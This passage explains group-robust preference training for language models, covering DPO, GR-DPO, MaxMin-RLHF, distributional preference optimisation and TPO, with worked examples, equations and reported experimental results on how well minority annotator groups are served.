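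Dialect is also an unreliable sign of race. As *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) points out, not all African Americans speak African American English, and not all its speakers are African American. The autocomplete test used tweets labelled by this study's method, so its groups were estimates. Sorting messages by language can add another error. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) describes language-identification tools that wrongly labelled African Americans' messages as non-English more often than White people's. An evaluation that used such a tool to select English messages would discard some of the messages most likely to reveal a gap.

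## Group-robust training on human preferences

The training methods described so far assume that every example has a right answer. Preference data record which of two answers someone liked better, and two people can disagree without either being wrong. A model that learns the average annotator's preferences may therefore serve a minority badly, however much data it is trained on.

### How DPO learns from pairs

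Each example is a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of such choices, gives every answer a hidden score called a reward, *r*, and assumes that

probability of preferring *y*₊ = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₊) − *r*(*x*, *y*₋)), where σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*m*)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%.

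Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two stages. The developer first trains a reward model to predict people's choices, then trains the language model to write answers with high rewards. A penalty, scaled by a number β, keeps the language model close to a reference model, which is usually the same language model before preference training.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The best solution to the second stage has a known form:

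π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) × *e*^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where π is the trained model's probability for an answer, π_ref is the reference model's, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*).

*Z* depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from the other's. The loss on a pair is then −log σ(*m*), with the margin

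*m* = β log[π(*y*₊|*x*)/π_ref(*y*₊|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*₋|*x*)/π_ref(*y*₋|*x*)].

At the start of training the two models are identical, so *m* = 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β = 1 and training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected one's. Then *m* = log 4, σ(*m*) = 0.8 and the loss is 0.223. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly affect training most. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Neuwinger and colleagues later used DPO in their safety training across languages.

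### When two groups want opposite answers

Suppose 90% of annotators belong to group A and prefer a short answer to some prompt, while the 10% in group B prefer a long one. The model's input doesn't include which group a person belongs to. Let *p* be the probability the model assigns to an annotator preferring the short answer. The average loss, −0.9 log *p* − 0.1 log(1 − *p*), is lowest at *p* = 0.9, while the higher of the two groups' losses is lowest at *p* = 0.5.

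| Objective | *p* | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

In DPO, *p* is the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the short answer, not the probability that the model gives it. To reach *p* = 0.9, training has to multiply the model's odds of giving the short answer by 9^(1/β). This factor is 9 with β = 1, but about 3.5 billion with β = 0.1, a common setting. The model would then almost always give the short answer, and B's 10% of the votes would have almost no effect on its answers.

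At *p* = 0.5 the margin is zero, so the trained model keeps the reference model's odds. The worst-group objective therefore protects B by keeping the model from learning anything from this disagreement. If the reference model gave the short answer 80% of the time, the trained model would too.

This is fairer to B by the maximin standard. But if the reference model gives each answer half the time, the share of users who get the answer they want falls from 90% with the average loss to 50% with the worst-group loss. The result would be the same if B were 1% of annotators, because the objective ignores group size. Ignoring group size is hard to defend for a matter of taste such as length, especially as B's users can ask for more detail. It is easier to defend if the short answer leaves out a warning that B's users need. If the two groups disagree about a fact, giving them equal weight could misinform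 both.

A short summary followed by the details might suit everyone better than choosing at random between the other two answers. Neither objective directly rewards that answer unless annotators have compared it with those two.

### GR-DPO: naming the group

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) avoids the conflict by adding the group's name to the prompt. The model can then learn to give A short answers and B long ones, with a loss close to zero for both. It may still do worse on a group that has little data or whose preferences are hard to learn, so GR-DPO also applies group DRO, which minimises the highest of the groups' mean DPO losses.

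As in group DRO, training alternates between updating the group weights and updating the model. But GR-DPO draws pairs at random from the whole dataset, so larger groups come up more often. To compensate, it multiplies each pair's loss by *N*/*N*ᵍ in both updates, where *N* is the total number of pairs and *N*ᵍ is the number in that pair's group. If A has 90% of the pairs and B has 10%, this factor is about 1.1 for A's pairs and 10 for B's.

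Ramesh and colleagues proved that the error after *T* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* if the loss is convex and bounded and doesn't change too steeply. They showed that this holds for log-linear models, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to *e*^(θ·φ(*x*, *y*)). φ is a fixed list of features, and training changes only the numbers in θ, as when a developer trains only a network's last layer. The guarantee doesn't extend to training the whole network, and it is weaker when one group is small, because halving the smallest group's share doubles the number of steps needed for the same bound.

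To limit the cost to average performance, a developer can instead minimise

(1 − χ) × (average loss) + χ × (highest group loss).

In the example with unnamed groups, χ = 0.25 gives *p* = 0.675, with losses of 0.39 for A and 1.12 for B. Any χ above about 0.44 gives the full worst-group solution, *p* = 0.5.

#### The test on opinion surveys

Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model, on multiple-choice questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international opinion surveys. They used 572 questions answered in Nigeria, 570 in Egypt, 376 in India, 309 in China and 712 in Japan. 80% were for training and 10% each for validation and testing. For each question, they treated the country's most popular answer as the preferred one and another option, chosen at random, as the rejected one.

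This test replaced the DPO loss with a squared loss from a related method, identity preference optimisation (IPO). IPO trains towards a fixed margin, because DPO can keep increasing the margin when the data contain only one preference for each pair. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for group-robust preference training in general than for GR-DPO itself.

Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than ordinary IPO, and a smaller difference in loss between the best- and worst-served countries. The paper gives these results as graphs, without exact figures. Training moved weight towards the second and fifth groups, on which the model had already done worse before preference training. These are Egypt and Japan if the groups are numbered in the order listed. Japan had the most data of the five countries, so balancing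 them by size would have reduced its influence.

The test sets were small, with about 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan. At 75% accuracy, the margin of error for Japan would be about 10 points either way, so the size of any improvement is uncertain.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. In that case the groups' losses stay close together, the weights barely change, and the method behaves much like ordinary training. In tests on artificial data, it was only slightly better than fixed weights when the groups differed in size alone.

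### When naming the group helps

The survey prompts began "Opinion of people in (country-name) on", so answering them required knowing the country. A Nigerian who asks a chatbot about immigration usually isn't asking what Nigerians think about it. If the chatbot adds "Nigeria" to the prompt and answers with the most popular Nigerian opinion, it is stereotyping the user. If 55% of a country's people hold one view and 45% another, training on the most popular answer teaches the model to give the first view every time, which is wrong for the other 45%.

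Naming a user's group helps when the group determines the right answer, as a user's country determines which emergency number to call. For matters of taste, stating the preference is more useful than naming the group. "I like detailed answers" helps a member of B more than a guess based on their group, and it also helps members of A who like detail.

GR-DPO also needs the group's name whenever someone uses the model, whereas ordinary group DRO needs it only in training. A developer would have to ask users for their group or guess it, and a stated identity can have side effects, such as the extra refusals that Haq and Saldías found for Black users.

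### Learning separate reward models

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) requires a record of which annotator made each choice, but no group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the model that best explains that person's choices, and then retrains each model on the choices of its own annotators. It repeats these two steps until the reward models settle. Reinforcement learning then repeatedly finds the reward model that gives the language model's answers the lowest average reward, and trains the language model to raise that reward.

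Chakraborty and colleagues argue against a single reward model for the reason shown in the example above. It learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. They prove that the resulting language model must fall short of a group's ideal by at least a certain amount, which grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive.

They measured the effect on reward models trained with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows the accuracy a developer would see on test users with the same mix of groups as the training data.

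| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Overall accuracy at that mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the reward model does worse than guessing for the minority, but its overall accuracy is as good as at 1:1. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the problem.

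Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, an open-weight model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model. For the second group in each of three pairs, the model trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 60.0%, 56.0% and 55.6% of comparisons. The model trained with a single reward model at a 10:1 ratio won 45.1%, 46.0% and 45.0%. Win rates for the first group in each pair were also slightly higher with MaxMin-RLHF.

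But the separate reward models were trained on an even mix of users, so the fairest comparison is with a single reward model trained at 1:1, whose win rates for the second groups were 52.0%, 54.0% and 52.6%. Against that model, the advantage is 2 to 8 points, measured on only 50 test prompts. Simulated users who each follow one of two written descriptions are also easier to sort into groups than real people.

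In a smaller test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. One model could satisfy everyone here because the two preferences are compatible. If one group wants short answers and the other wants long ones, separate reward models show the conflict, but a single language model still cannot fully satisfy both groups.

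### Fitting the spread of views within a group

Members of a group disagree too. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, trained models with DPO on opinions from a single country and found that the margins for the least common views were negative and kept getting worse. Their alternative, group distributional preference optimisation, has the model first choose a belief, such as "somewhat good job", and then write an answer that expresses it. The loss has two parts:

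loss = (difference between the model's beliefs and the group's) + (DPO loss on answers, given the belief).

The first part teaches the model how common each belief is. In the second part, preference pairs from people with opposite beliefs no longer cancel out, because the model conditions its answer on the belief.

Yao and colleagues tested this on synthetic conversations based on GlobalOpinionQA. The table shows how far the distribution of opinions generated by Pythia-2.8B, a small open-weight model, was from each country's real distribution. They measured this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions.

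| Country | Training on example answers | DPO | Fitting the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO made the distribution much worse than training on the example answers alone had, and the new method improved it. The written answers were less reliable than the beliefs. GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% of the answers contained the belief the model had just chosen. The method also needs a separate model for each group, and data in which people's beliefs are explicit.

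These methods would treat the short and long answers very differently. The table assumes that only two answers are possible, that the reference model gives each half the time, and that β = 0.1. In the third row, all annotators count as one group.

| Method | A gets its wish | B gets its wish | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | almost 100% | almost 0% | 90% |
| Worst-group training, groups not named | 50% | 50% | 50% |
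| Fitting the spread | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Group named correctly | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Matching the spread of views makes sense for a model that simulates a survey, where 10% of the answers should express B's view. But when B wants help, the model in effect picks a view at random, so its answer usually doesn't reflect B's.

### TPO: guarding against three kinds of change

GR-DPO guards against changes in the groups' shares but assumes that each group keeps sending the same prompts and wanting the same answers. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, propose a method that drops both assumptions. Their objective is

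min over θ of [ max over ω of Σ ωᵍ*R*ᵍ(θ) ],

where ωᵍ is group *g*'s weight and *R*ᵍ is its loss after the worst allowed changes to its prompts and preferences. A separate limit applies at each level.

**Group shares.** The group weights can differ from the groups' shares of the training data by only a set amount. If the data is split 90/10 between groups A and B and the limit is 20 percentage points, B's weight can rise to at most 30%. In the example with opposite wishes and unnamed groups, this limit alone would give *p* = 0.7.

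A language model turns a prompt into lists of numbers before processing it. The training program shifts these numbers slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the model on the shifted numbers. Jian and Yang acknowledge that such shifts may not capture every real change in wording.

**Preferences.** The method allows for a share ρ of annotators' choices to be the other way round. Reversing a choice with margin *m* adds exactly *m* to its loss, so the loss on a pair becomes

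log(1 + *e*^(−*m*)) + ρ × max(*m*, 0).

For ρ between 0 and ½, this is lowest at *m* = log((1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ = 0.1, the best margin is 2.2, which corresponds to *p* = 0.9. When all the recorded choices for a pair agree, the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

#### What the tests found

Jian and Yang built their main experiment from short social-media texts. A reward model scored possible continuations for fear and anger, and the language model had to learn which continuation scored higher. The six groups were clusters of similar texts, making up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data. For testing, they made the clusters equal in size, replaced up to one word per prompt with a synonym, changed the scoring from mostly fear to mostly anger, or did all three. The table shows worst-group accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over three runs. The "group weights only"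 column is a version of GR-DPO.

| Test data | DPO | Group weights only | Prompt changes only | Full TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 77.8% | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.1% |
| Equal clusters | 76.2% | 76.8% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Synonyms | 77.0% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 82.6% |
| Changed preferences | 78.2% | 79.2% | 83.0% | 82.3% |
| All three changes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 79.7% | 79.9% |

Most of the gain comes from the prompt changes. Adjusting the group weights alone hardly helps, perhaps partly because of how Jian and Yang chose their settings. They selected settings by average accuracy, which greatly reduced the benefit of group DRO in Idrissi and colleagues' tests, and they let at most 20% of the total weight move between clusters.

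TPO's largest gain, 7.3 points, is on data like the training data, and none of the changes lowered DPO's accuracy by more than 1.6 points. So for this model, the results are better evidence that TPO learns the small clusters well than that it prevents accuracy on them from falling when conditions change.

TPO raised worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four changed tests, by 4.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 3.3 for Qwen2.5-3B and 4.7 for Llama-3.2-3B. The gain for Llama-3.2-1B was 0.5 points, less than the variation between runs.

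*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses no group labels and guards against any shift within a chosen distance of the whole dataset. Jian and Yang tested the Wasserstein version of this method. With the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, it averaged 80.3% for the worst group on the four changed tests, compared with 81.6% for TPO and 76.9% for DPO. With Llama-3.2-1B, it scored below DPO.

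TPO did not appear to harm general ability. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 28.8% on six standard benchmarks after TPO and 28.3% after DPO. TPO training took about 15 minutes longer. But none of the groups in these experiments were groups of people, so whether TPO makes a chatbot serve its users more equally is untested.

#### Why the smallest group sets the error bound

Jian and Yang also prove a limit on how far the trained parameters can be from the best ones for their objective. It shrinks in proportion to

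1/(*n*_min)^(1/4),

where *n*_min is the number of training pairs in the smallest group. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many pairs from that group. If the smallest group has 300 pairs, that means 4,800, and extra pairs from the larger groups don't improve the limit at all.

The proof assumes a log-linear model, as the GR-DPO proof does. It also assumes that the pairs are varied enough to determine every parameter under any allowed mix of groups and change of prompts. The 4,500 new pairs would therefore need to cover the range of things that the group's members ask about and disagree on, rather than repeat the same few comparisons with small changes.
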